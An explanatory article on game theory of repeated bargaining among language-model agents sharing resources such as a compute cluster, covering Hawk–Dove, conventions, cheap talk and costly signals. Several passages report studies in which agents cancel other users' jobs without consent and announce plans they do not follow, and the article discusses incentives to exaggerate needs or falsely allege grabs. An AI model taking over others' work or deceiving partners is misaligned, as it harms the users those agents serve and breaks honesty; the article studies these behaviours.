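# Cooperative signalling and defection in repeated bargaining among AI agents that share resources

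## The question and the games used to study it

In repeated bargaining, the same AI agents, each acting for a different user, divide something of value many times, such as computing capacity, a budget, network bandwidth or the gains from a deal. Recent experiments mostly use language-model agents, which are large language models that act over many steps with a goal, a set of tools and often a memory. The theory behind this work is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists and biologists first applied it to people, firms and animals. The practical question is whether an agent gains more by signalling that it will cooperate or by skipping the signals and taking what it can.

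In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) set up a small version of the problem. Four researchers, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa, leave 92 jobs to run overnight on a shared computing cluster, and each researcher has an agent to look after their jobs. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, but the budget is only 100 million. Every job starts automatically within about 25 minutes. If no agent steps in, the jobs use up the budget in a little over five hours, and none of them finishes because each still needs nearly ten more hours.

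Somebody has to give way, and the users have told their agents things that bear on who it should be. Rosa's job can wait until Friday. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and he doesn't mind losing some. Nadia's results feed a launch decision on Monday. The agents can write to one another, so Rosa's agent could offer to stand aside tonight in return for a place later in the week. That would be a cooperative signal, a message or action that shows an agent is willing to share, take turns or concede. The cluster's rules also let any agent cancel any job, including another user's, and a log records who did it. Each run of the experiment covered a single night, but on a real cluster the same four agents would meet again the next evening.

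### Why silence might pay, and why it might not

One argument for silence is that messages take time to write and answer, and the budget runs down in the meantime. In another of their environments, a clinic's booking calendar, Paliskara and colleagues found that teams without a message channel did as well as teams with one, or better, for four of the five models, though the silent agents could still read shared patient notes. A signal also reveals information that can weaken the sender's position. Once Viktor's agent learns that Rosa's job can wait until Friday, it has less reason to trim its own, and it may expect the same favour the next night. An agent that keeps offering to concede teaches the others to wait for the offer. If an agent instead says nothing and keeps its jobs running, the others must either give way or ruin the night's work for everybody, and a sensible partner gives way.

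Partners can respond to defection, and O'Connor (2019) describes the main responses in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, a survey of how cooperation can evolve. A player can copy its partner's last move (tit-for-tat), or cooperate until the first betrayal and never again (grim trigger). It can also tell third parties, who then treat the offender accordingly. Where players choose their partners, cooperators can pick each other and leave the rest to play among themselves. The option to leave changes players' incentives even in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which each player may opt out for a payoff worse than mutual cooperation but better than mutual defection. Mutual defection is then no longer stable, because either player would rather leave.

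If taking silently is the best policy for Viktor's agent, the same reasoning applies to the other three. But if all four agents follow it, the result is again a night when nothing finishes.

### Three games

Which of these arguments is strongest depends heavily on the payoffs. Three small games cover most of the cases in the literature. Each table lists the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

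In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Defection means taking the action that pays oneself more now at the others' expense, in breach of an agreement or of what cooperation requires. O'Connor uses these payoffs:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Moving from mutual defection (1, 1) to mutual cooperation (2, 2) would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can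 bring it about alone.

The Hawk–Dove game, also called Chicken, is a contest over a resource in which each side either insists or yields. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and losing a fight lowers an agent's payoff by 10. If both agents insist, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

| Hawk–Dove | Partner insists | Partner yields |
|---|---|---|
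| Agent insists | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| Agent yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

In this game, the best choice depends on what the partner does. Against a partner that yields, insisting gives 4 and yielding gives 2. Against a partner that insists, insisting gives −3 and yielding gives 0. Insisting therefore does better on average only if the partner yields more than 60 percent of the time. The game has two equilibria in which one side insists and the other yields, and a third in which each insists at random 40 percent of the time. In the third, both agents sometimes insist at once, which lowers each agent's average to 1.2, compared with the 2 each would get by sharing.

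The Nash demand game is closer to haggling. Two players each name a share; both get what they named if the shares fit the total, and nothing otherwise. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, allow three demands, as percentages of the whole:

| Nash demand game | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
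| Agent demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Agent demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Agent demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The cells with two zeros represent an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal. The game has three equilibria, at 30 and 70, at 50 and 50, and at 70 and 30, and in each of them the demands add up to exactly 100. Asking for 70 gives a higher average payoff than asking for 50 only if the agent meets partners who ask for 30 more than two and a half times as often as it meets partners who ask for 50.

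The games differ in how a self-interested partner should respond to an opponent that will not budge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its best reply within the round is to defect as well. In Hawk–Dove and the Nash demand game, its best reply is to give way, because 0 is better than −3 in the first and 30 percent is better than nothing in the second. The argument for aggression rests mostly on these two games, and the night on the cluster looks more like them than like the Prisoner's Dilemma, since everybody gets nothing if nobody yields. But a partner gives way only if it can tell in time that the opponent is firm, so an agent that never communicates may find its partner insisting too.

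The games also differ in what an agent can offer to persuade an aggressor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can propose moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, which is a Pareto improvement. When one agent in Hawk–Dove already holds the whole resource, or takes 70 percent in the demand game, no change to that round can help its partner without leaving the aggressor worse off, so the partner's leverage has to come from outside the round.

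### Repetition, conventions and signals

That leverage usually comes from the next round. In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so each can respond to what the others did before. How much the future restrains them depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to this one. A payoff of 2 in every round forever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ is 0.9 but only 4 when δ is 0.5. The same δ can represent the chance of meeting again, since a fixed probability that the game ends after each round has the same effect as a fixed discount rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash made this point in comments on the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950. An AI agent therefore has little future payoff to lose if it expects to be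 replaced tomorrow or if its partner keeps no memory.

Agents that keep meeting may also settle into a convention. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that everybody follows because everybody else does, where some other regularity would have served as well. Driving on the right is the usual example. His account is arguably still the received view, as *Convention for One Thought* (2026) notes, but it fits pure coordination better than bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) illustrates this with the economist Robert Sugden's rule for Hawk–Dove, under which a player insists if it already holds the item and yields if it does not. With the payoffs above, an outsider that breaks the rule gets −3 instead of 0, and a holder that breaks it gets 2 instead of 4, so the rule is self-enforcing. Lewis's definition excludes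 it because he requires each player to want the others to conform, and a player that insists would rather see everyone else yield. A wider definition is more useful for bargaining, in which a convention is a self-enforcing rule for who gets what, which each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do. Such a rule can be unfair, for example if one agent always asks for 70 and its partner always asks for 30.

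A signal can be cheap talk or costly. Cheap talk is free to send and binds nobody, like a message that reads "I will pause half my jobs at midnight". *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) points out, in a discussion of language models that negotiate, that cheap talk can still change the outcome even among perfectly rational agents, because it can help them choose among several equilibria. A costly signal lowers the sender's payoff by more than an exploiter would gain from sending it. O'Connor's example is the apology. Suppose an agent has defected once in the Prisoner's Dilemma above and now gets 1 point a round because its partner no longer trusts it. With 20 rounds left, it can restore trust by giving up 5 points as an apology. If it then cooperates, it gains an extra point in each round, 20 in all, and ends up 15 ahead. If it defects again at once, it gains 2 extra points in a single round, loses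 its partner's trust again, and ends up 3 behind. If the apology were free, an agent that planned to defect could gain by apologising again and again.

### Four behaviours that studies mix together

An agent is often loosely called aggressive if it demands a large share, refuses to concede or takes resources without asking. Studies often treat these behaviours, along with silence and broken promises, as one trait. But they can occur separately, and there is no reason to expect them to benefit the agent equally.

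Sending no signal is the mildest of these. A silent agent may still be accommodating. Rosa's agent, for example, could pause its own job without announcing it. In many experiments, the agents are silent because the researchers gave them no channel. Those results show what happens without communication, which may differ from what happens to one agent that declines to communicate while the others talk.

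In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems (2026)*, five agents that run different services request shares of one server's computing power. Each agent does its own task better with a larger share, but if their total requests pass a threshold, the server cuts every agent's allocation. An agent in this set-up can therefore do damage by openly requesting a large share, without deceiving the others or interfering with their work.

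The plainest form of taking without asking is a takeover, in which an agent stops or shrinks another agent's work on a shared resource without consent. On the cluster, this breaks no written rule. Taking without asking need not be strategic. *Teaming Up with AI (2026)* repeats an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up the token budget of an entire course.

An agent that never signals cannot break a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure promise-breaking by recording, in each round, what an agent plans in private, what it announces, and what it then does. This distinguishes an agent that changed its plan after announcing it from one that never planned to do what it announced. They also found that some models treat an announcement as binding and others treat it as cheap talk, so what looks like betrayal to one agent may be ordinary play to another.

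Even when these behaviours are distinguished, it is hard to infer an agent's intent from how it plays a game. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, argues that the behaviour of current language-model agents depends heavily on framing and is not very strategic, so a "defection" in a toy game may reflect confusion. It suggests testing properties one at a time, including whether an agent keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, whether it can use threats effectively, and how easily others can exploit it.

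### Three measures of advantage

"Coming out ahead" has at least three meanings. An agent can earn more than its partner. It can earn more than it would have earned by cooperating. And the group as a whole can end up with more or less than it would have had. Ten rounds of the games above, without discounting, are enough to pull these apart:

| Ten rounds in which one agent always defects or insists | Aggressor | Partner | Each, if both cooperate | Group total | Group total, if both cooperate |
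|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partner plays tit-for-tat | 12 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, partner always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Hawk–Dove, partner always yields | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Hawk–Dove, partner always insists | −30 | −30 | 20 | −60 | 40 |

Against tit-for-tat, the defector beats its partner 12 to 9 but earns 8 points fewer than the 20 it would have earned by cooperating. A tournament that scored each match by who finished ahead would record a win. For the user who sent the agent, the comparison with cooperation usually matters more, unless the user cares about relative position, as a firm fighting a rival for market share might. Cooperation earns 20 points with a partner that reciprocates, but that is not a realistic baseline for an agent whose partner always insists.

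Aggression can lower the group's total even as the aggressor gains, as it does against the partner that always cooperates. It can also leave the total unchanged. In Hawk–Dove, a yielding partner loses exactly what the aggressor gains, so aggression changes only how the total is divided. When the things at stake differ in value, aggression may even raise the total. In the cluster experiment, Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best achievable. Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, but this score does not reflect whose jobs the agents killed.

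## Theory: how repetition and conventions limit aggression

### Strangers who meet once

Suppose agents from a large group meet in random pairs, and none of them remembers or recognises another. They play the Hawk–Dove game with the payoffs used earlier, a resource worth 4 and a loss of 10 for the side that loses a fight. If a fraction q of the agents insist, an agent that insists earns 4 − 7q on average and an agent that yields earns 2 − 2q. These averages are equal when q is 0.4, which is the random equilibrium described earlier.

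In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) derived the general formula for fights between animals. Each contestant insists with a probability equal to the value of winning divided by the loss from injury, here 4/10. This strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that when everybody uses it, no rare alternative can do better. For AI agents, the counterpart of natural selection would be developers or users copying whichever policy earned the most.

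When each agent insists 40 percent of the time, both insist in 16 percent of contests, and each of those fights destroys 10 points. Each agent therefore loses an average of 0.8 points per contest, which is the whole difference between the 1.2 it gets and the 2 it would get from sharing.

An agent that always insists, a permanent hawk, earns 1.2 in this group, the same as an agent that always yields. The hawk's partners average −1.2, while the yielding agent's partners average 2.8. The hawk therefore finishes 2.4 points ahead of its partner on average, but the pair's total is 4 points lower than if it had yielded.

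How often agents insist depends heavily on the penalty for losing a fight. If the penalty were 40, agents would insist only 10 percent of the time and average 1.8. If it were 3, less than the resource is worth, insisting would be the better choice whatever the partner did, so everybody would insist and average 0.5. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Software agents may often be in this position, for example when the only penalty for a clash is a rejected request that they can resend immediately.

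Agents can also contest a resource by waiting, and whichever holds out longer wins it. In Maynard Smith and Parker's model of this "war of attrition", the stable behaviour is to give up at a random moment. If the prize is worth 4 units of waiting, each side is prepared to wait 4 units on average. The contest ends when the first side gives up, so the average wait is 2 units. Each side wins half the time, which is worth 2 units, so its average gain is zero.

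### When the same partner comes back

If two agents meet repeatedly, remember what happened and share every round, each earns 2/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that grabs the whole resource gets 4 in that round. If its partner then insists in every later round, the grabber can do no better than yield and earn nothing more. Sharing is therefore at least as good as grabbing when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, sharing earns 20 in total and grabbing earns 4.

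A threat deters only if the agent that makes it would want to carry it out. Here the partner would, because once the grabber yields, the partner earns 4 points a round by insisting, twice what it earned by sharing. Each side is then making its best reply to the other. Retaliation is also an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but both sides then earn only 1 point a round. With the earlier payoffs, the threshold there also happens to be 1/2.

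The response need not last forever. How patient the agents must be depends on what follows the grab:

| What follows a grab in Hawk–Dove | Smallest δ at which sharing holds |
|---|---|
| Partner insists forever and the grabber yields | 0.50 |
| Partner insists for three rounds, then both share again | 0.54 |
| Both insist for one round, then share again | 0.60 |
| Partner insists for two rounds, then both share again | 0.62 |
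| Both insist at random 40 percent of the time, forever | 0.71 |

The last row uses a method introduced by the economist James Friedman, in which players respond to a deviation by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the single-round game. The row with one round of mutual fighting follows a construction in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986). Both agents take −3 in that round. An agent could avoid the loss by yielding, but the construction would then restart the fight in the next round. If δ is at least 0.6, the agent prefers to fight and take the loss immediately.

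A known last round undermines cooperation less in Hawk–Dove than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides defect in the last round whatever happened before, so nothing deters defection in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that this need not happen in games with several equilibria, and Hawk–Dove has three. Two agents could share until two rounds remain, then take turns having the whole resource. Without discounting, an agent that grabs the resource early gains 2 and forfeits a turn worth 4.

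### An aggressor that never backs down

Every threshold in the table assumes that the grabber cares about its later payoffs and responds to them. This assumption may fail if the agent has been instructed never to concede or keeps no memory of earlier rounds.

The partner of such an agent does best by yielding every time, which gets it 0 a round instead of −3. The aggressor then gets 4 a round, for a discounted total of 40 at δ = 0.9, compared with 20 from sharing.

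The partner might still fight for a round to test whether the aggressor will ever yield. Suppose it does so once, hoping the aggressor will go back to sharing, and gives in for good if that fails. The test reduces the partner's payoff by 3. At δ = 0.9, a return to sharing is worth 18, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least one in six. At δ = 0.5, a return to sharing is worth only 2, so the test is never worthwhile. A partner that expects few further meetings should therefore give way. Short relationships favour the stubborn agent because they weaken the threat of retaliation and also make it less worthwhile to test whether the agent will yield. Whether others believe that an agent will never yield depends on its reputation.

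Fudenberg and Maskin analyse a related difficulty with a game in which the punisher loses 2 points a round while holding the offender to 0. The punisher will do this only under threat of a worse punishment, which someone else must have a reason to carry out, and so on. With discounting, the punishments cannot keep getting worse, because extra rounds eventually add almost nothing to their severity. For two players, their solution is the mutual punishment described above. For three or more, they reward the punishers with a slightly higher payoff afterwards. Both solutions still require that the offender would rather stop.

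### First to arrive keeps it

Agents can avoid fights without threats if they have a rule for who yields, such as taking turns. The agent whose turn it is insists, and the other's best reply is to yield, so the rule holds even if the discount factor δ is zero. The agent that goes first earns a little more (about 21 points against 19 at δ = 0.9).

Another rule is that the first to arrive keeps the resource. This is Sugden's possession rule, with arrival deciding who the holder is. Suppose each agent arrives first half the time. A follower of the rule insists when it is first and yields when it is second. The table gives the average payoff per contest to the agent named on the left:

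| Agent | Meets a follower | Meets a permanent hawk | Meets an agent that always yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of the rule | 2 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Permanent hawk | 0.5 | −3 | 4 |
| Always yields | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two followers average 2 points each, the same as if they had shared. When a hawk arrives before a follower, the follower yields, so the hawk gets 4 and the follower gets 0. When the hawk arrives second, neither yields and both get −3. The hawk therefore averages 0.5 and the follower −1.5. The hawk outscores its partner by 2 points on average but earns 1.5 less than followers earn with each other. The pair's total averages −1, compared with 4 for two followers.

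Yielding too readily is also a mistake in this group. An agent that always yields averages 1 because it gives away resources the rule would have let it keep.

How well a hawk does depends on how many agents always yield. Against a yielder, a hawk earns 4 and a follower earns 3. In a group of followers and yielders, a hawk earns more than a follower only if yielders make up more than 60 percent. A group can drift towards that state if hawks are already common. In a group of hawks and followers, followers earn 1.5 more than hawks regardless of how many hawks there are. But when hawks exceed 40 percent, an agent earns more by always yielding than by following the rule, and each agent that switches to yielding increases what hawks earn.

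Arrival order works as a rule even though it has nothing to do with who needs the resource or who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the reverse rule, under which the latecomer takes the resource, is just as stable. They also find that when one side has more to gain, a rule favouring that side and a rule favouring the other are both stable, but a population that starts out ignoring the difference can evolve only the first. On the shared cluster, that first rule would favour Nadia, whose results feed Monday's launch decision, over Rosa, who can wait until Friday.

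A rule based on arrival order is generally harder to cheat than one based on need. An agent can call every job urgent, but it has a harder time faking a timestamp in a log that somebody else keeps. The same paper describes a similar bluff among animals that settle fights by size. They evolve manes and crests that make them look bigger, and the bluff spreads if rivals cannot detect it.

Grafen (1987) raises the more serious objection to ownership rules in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. He points out that losing a fight harms an animal partly by depriving it of future wins. Where territories last for years and vacancies are rare, an animal without a territory has almost no future wins to lose, so it will fight, and respect for ownership breaks down. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It arises under any rule under which some individuals always lose.

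In the running example, suppose that 8 of the 10 points lost in a fight represent later contests that the loser misses. An agent whose user always submits jobs last has no such contests to miss. It loses only 2 points if it is beaten, so its average payoff from fighting is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and it has no reason to yield for 0. Grafen contrasts long-term territories with the patches of sunlight that speckled wood butterflies occupy, which vanish within hours, so a butterfly without a patch may soon find one. A nightly allocation is like a patch of sunlight, and a permanent reservation like a long-term territory. In his account, deference to age is safer than deference to size because the young eventually grow old, and by the same logic a queue is safer than a fixed ranking.

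A random signal can also settle which agent insists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Robert Aumann's idea of correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on a shared random signal such as a coin toss or a traffic light. If a scheduler tosses a coin each night and announces who may insist, neither agent always has to yield, each averages 2, and neither gains by ignoring the toss.

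### Many stable divisions

Repetition can support other arrangements besides equal sharing. The general result, known as the folk theorem, depends on each player's reservation value, which is the lowest average payoff that the others can force on it. In Hawk–Dove this is 0, since an agent can always yield. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than its reservation value can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, if the players are patient enough. Their equilibria are also "perfect", meaning that the players would want to carry out every threat.

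The theorem requires that the game have no known last round and that players can see what the others did. With three or more players, their payoffs must also be able to vary separately, so that the group can reward one player without rewarding all. Fudenberg and Maskin give a three-player game in which everyone always receives the same payoff, so no one can punish an offender without punishing everyone. In that game, some payoffs above the reservation value cannot be equilibrium payoffs, however patient the players are.

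Because the theorem is so general, it rules out very little. Two patient agents could settle into a pattern in which one takes everything in seven rounds out of eight, for averages of 3.5 and 0.5. They could also repeatedly share for two rounds and then fight for one, for an average of 1/3 each. Both patterns can be stable because each agent averages more than 0.

Impatience somewhat narrows the range of deals that repetition can sustain. Suppose the agents can divide each round's 4 points unequally, and a grab still takes all 4 but leaves the grabber with nothing in later rounds. An agent with a share of s keeps to the deal if s/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, so its discount factor δ must be at least 1 − s/4. An equal split needs 0.5, a share of 1 needs 0.75, and a share of 0.4 needs 0.9. The equal split holds at lower discount factors than the others because neither agent has less to lose than its partner.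 But agents that expect to meet nightly for months may have a δ well above 0.9, and then repetition protects a lopsided deal nearly as well as a fair one.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that, in long games with a fixed end, a small chance of facing a "crazy" player, one that follows a rule regardless of its payoff, can also support almost any of the same outcomes. The outcome depends on the kind of craziness one assumes.

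So something outside the payoffs has to pick the arrangement. In *Convention* (1969), Lewis explains that people can reach the matching expectations they need by agreeing, following precedent, or choosing an option that stands out. He took the last idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose experimental subjects often coordinated far better than chance without communicating. Schelling called such an option a focal point. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, quotes a passage from his 1960 book that describes it as a clue that lets each person guess what the other expects of him. An even split and order of arrival are obvious candidates.

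A focal point can work even if neither agent is certain the other will follow it. With the Hawk–Dove payoffs, the first to arrive should insist if it thinks the latecomer is more than 60 percent likely to yield, and the latecomer should yield if it thinks the first is more than 40 percent likely to insist.

But precedent can be ambiguous. In Lewis's example, a telephone call gets cut off. Yesterday you rang me, the line dropped, and you called back. Today I rang you and the line dropped again. The precedent could be that you call back, or that the original caller does, which today is me. Agents on the cluster would face the same ambiguity if Rosa's agent stood aside last night. Viktor's agent might conclude that Rosa's agent stands aside, while Rosa's agent concludes that whichever agent has the latest deadline does.

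Lewis also discusses how to divide scarce grazing land, but he assumes that nobody thinks it worthwhile to take another's portion. In repeated bargaining, agents are often tempted to do so. His account explains how they come to expect one division rather than another, but the risk of fights or lost cooperation has to deter them from taking more than their share. Simulations can address how such rules spread through whole populations.

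### Larger groups

The public goods game is a common model for more than two agents. Each of n agents has 1 point per round, which it can keep or put into a pool. The pool is multiplied by r, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divided equally among all the agents. Each agent ends the round with r if all contribute and with 1 if none do. If one agent withholds while all the others contribute, it keeps its point and still gets a share of the pool, for a total of 1 + r(n − 1)/n.

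Suppose all the agents stop contributing for good after anybody withholds. This threat is credible, since no agent gains by contributing alone. Cooperation then holds if

r/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + r(n − 1)/n + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

For r = 2 and four agents, a withholder gets 2.5 instead of 2 in the first round, and 1 instead of 2 in each round after that. The threshold for δ is 0.33. With 16 agents, the withholder gets 2.875 in the first round and the threshold rises to 0.47. The threshold never exceeds 1/r, here 0.5, however large the group. The multiplier matters more than the number of agents. With r = 1.2, even four agents need a δ of 0.78.

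This makes large groups look almost as safe as small ones, but only if we assume that everybody responds. If only seven of the other 15 agents stop contributing, the withholder still gets 2 a round, exactly what it earned by cooperating, so it would not be deterred however patient it was. At least eight of the 15 have to stop, and each of them might prefer to leave that to the others.

### Misread actions and hidden defectors

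Errors harm large groups much more than the thresholds suggest. Suppose each agent's contribution reaches the pool, but one time in a hundred the others wrongly see it as withheld. The first false alarm comes after about 25 rounds on average with four agents, and after about seven with 16. If one false alarm ends cooperation for good and δ is 0.9, the average value of a round drops from 2 to 1.74 in the group of four and to 1.43 in the group of 16.

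Mistakes also hurt gentler strategies. If one of two tit-for-tat players in the Prisoner's Dilemma misreads a cooperative move as a defection, it defects in reply, the other retaliates, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 1.5 per round instead of 2 until another mistake changes the pattern. Short punishments limit the damage but require players to be more patient.

Conventions have the same weakness. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contestants fight more often when they cannot reliably read the cue meant to settle the contest. Under the first-to-arrive rule, if each agent independently mistakes its position with probability e, the average payoff is 2 − 5e(1 − e). The payoff falls to 1.55 at an error rate of 10 percent and to 1.2 at 20 percent, which is no better than the strangers did without a rule.

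Agents in Hawk–Dove also have a motive to misreport. The threat with the lowest threshold gives the victim of a grab the whole resource in every later round. At δ = 0.9 that is worth 36 points, compared with 18 from sharing, so an agent would gain by alleging a grab that never happened. If the accused knows it did nothing wrong and insists on the resource too, both get −3. The punishment in which both sides fight for one round removes this motive, because the accuser also loses points.

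Sometimes the agents can see that somebody defected but cannot tell who. In the public-good model they can still all respond by withholding their own contributions, since the size of the pool shows that one is missing, but this punishes the cooperators as well as the defector. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, studied games in which players see only a noisy public result of everyone's actions. Their central condition for the folk theorem to hold is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must affect the pattern of results differently from a deviation by the other.

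If agents sharing a cluster could see only the remaining token budget, they could not tell whose agent had overused it, because 10 million tokens of overuse by Viktor's agent would leave the same balance as 10 million by Omar's. Separate usage figures for each user would let them distinguish the two cases.

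## Theory: signals of cooperation and reputations for stubbornness

### When a free message is worth believing

Usage figures show what an agent has already done, but its partners often have only its word for what it will do next. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to a free, non-binding message about the sender's plans. The message is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends want to eat together and don't much mind where, one of them can settle the matter by naming a restaurant, because that message passes both tests.

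In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" meets neither condition. With the payoffs used earlier, the partner's cooperation gives the sender 2 extra points whether the sender cooperates or defects, so an honest agent and a cheat would both send the message. Once the partner believes it, the sender still earns more by defecting.

In 1990 Aumann described a harder case, based on a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 from stag and 8 from rabbits. But a hunter who intends to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that the promise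 carries no information. Farrell and Rabin accept this argument but suspect that talking would still lead both hunters to choose stag.

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) paired students in Barcelona at random in each of ten rounds, and one member of each pair sent the other a slip of paper stating an intended move. Pairs reached the better outcome in 86 percent of rounds with slips, compared with 13 to 21 percent (depending on the payoffs) without them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same way, 79 percent of the slips promised cooperation, but senders kept only 12 percent of those promises, and receivers rarely believed them.

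The order of events also affected the results, which came much closer to Aumann's prediction when senders had to commit to a move before writing their message. A language-model agent that settles on a plan in private and then writes to the others is in roughly the same position as these senders.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found weaker effects and concluded that agreements of this kind are fragile. Both players in their experiment sent messages. Charness quotes figures from an earlier version of their work, in which 81 percent of messages announced the better option and players chose it 42 percent of the time, up from 19 percent without messages. Their game was no riskier than the riskiest of Charness's. In both, choosing the better option is worthwhile only if the partner is at least seven-eighths likely to do the same. The difference in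 results may therefore come from how the players exchanged messages.

Messages can also describe facts, such as how much capacity a job needs, and agents may be tempted to exaggerate. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that vague messages can still be informative when this temptation is mild. Suppose Nadia's agent knows what fraction of the cluster its job needs, and the other agents consider every fraction equally likely. They want to leave it exactly that much, while it would like 5 percentage points more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the fraction left for the job and the fraction that side wants left.

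An agent that wants 5 percentage points more of a resource than it needs would pad an exact figure, so the figure would not be credible. It can credibly report which of three ranges its need falls in: below 13 percent, 13 to 47 percent, or above 47 percent. The other agents respond by leaving it about 7, 30 or 73 percent, respectively. If its job needs 40 percent, it would ideally get 45, which is closer to 30 than to 73, so it has no reason to claim the top range. If it wanted at least 25 points more than it needed, no message would be credible.

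### Announcing that you will insist or yield

In Hawk–Dove, the message "I will insist" is self-committing because a partner that believes the message will yield, and insisting is then the sender's best move. But the message alone is weak evidence, because an agent that would back down if challenged also wants its partner to believe it. "I will yield this round" is easy to believe because the sender has no reason to bluff when a partner that believes the message will take everything.

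Online sellers appear to send a signal of this kind. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale. Sellers in no hurry would not want to send that signal. If sale prices fell as much as offers did, the midpoints of those ranges would imply 8 percent more revenue per listing (0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08), ignoring the value of unsold items to their owners.

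Agents that meet repeatedly can offer to take turns by saying "you tonight, me tomorrow". An agent that plans to grab the resource gains little from this offer, because its partner takes the first turn and will insist on its next one too. "Let's share tonight" is a much less reliable signal of cooperation, since an agent that plans to grab would say it too.

Talk works less well when both sides speak and each wants a different outcome. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that even a small conflict of interest then prevents complete coordination. Suppose two people each get 2 from attending their own favourite event together, 1 from attending the other's favourite together, and 0 if they go separately. Without talk, choosing at random gives each an average of 0.67. Now suppose each announces an event first, and they follow the announcements if they match but otherwise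 choose at random. In equilibrium, each names their own favourite 80 percent of the time, so the announcements match in only 32 percent of cases. The average rises to 0.93, compared with 1.5 if they always met.

With the Hawk–Dove payoffs, the same procedure achieves nothing. An agent that announces it will yield gets 0 if the other announces that it will insist, which is less than the 1.2 it gets from choosing at random. Both agents therefore always announce that they will insist, so the messages don't determine which one yields.

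Agents can do better with a shared rule under which each names "odd" or "even" at random before seeing the other's word. One agent takes the resource if the words match, and the other takes it if they differ. Neither agent can change the odds, so the rule works like a scheduler's coin toss but needs no scheduler. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would settle a dispute this way, because each person would rather argue for the outcome they prefer. But developers could build the rule into their agents in advance.

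### Paying to be believed

A costly signal can separate honest agents from exploiters where free messages fail. Suppose an honest agent gains 2 a round from cooperating for ten rounds, while an exploiter can take 4 once before its partners exclude it. The honest agent would give up as much as 20 to get in, and the exploiter no more than 4. Requiring an opening sacrifice between 4 and 20 therefore deters only the exploiter. If the sacrifice is 5, the honest agent ends up with 15 and an exploiter would lose 1.

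Honest agents also give up points to send the signal, so the best signal is the one that works while using the fewest points. If each agent gives up 5 points, two cooperators lose 10 of the 40 they earn together. A deposit returned after ten clean rounds would take almost nothing from them, but someone would have to hold it and judge whether the rounds were clean.

A newcomer's signal of good faith has to use up real resources. Standing aside for three rounds deters only an exploiter that could have exploited another agent in the meantime. Any other exploiter can stand aside too and then take its payoff of 4.

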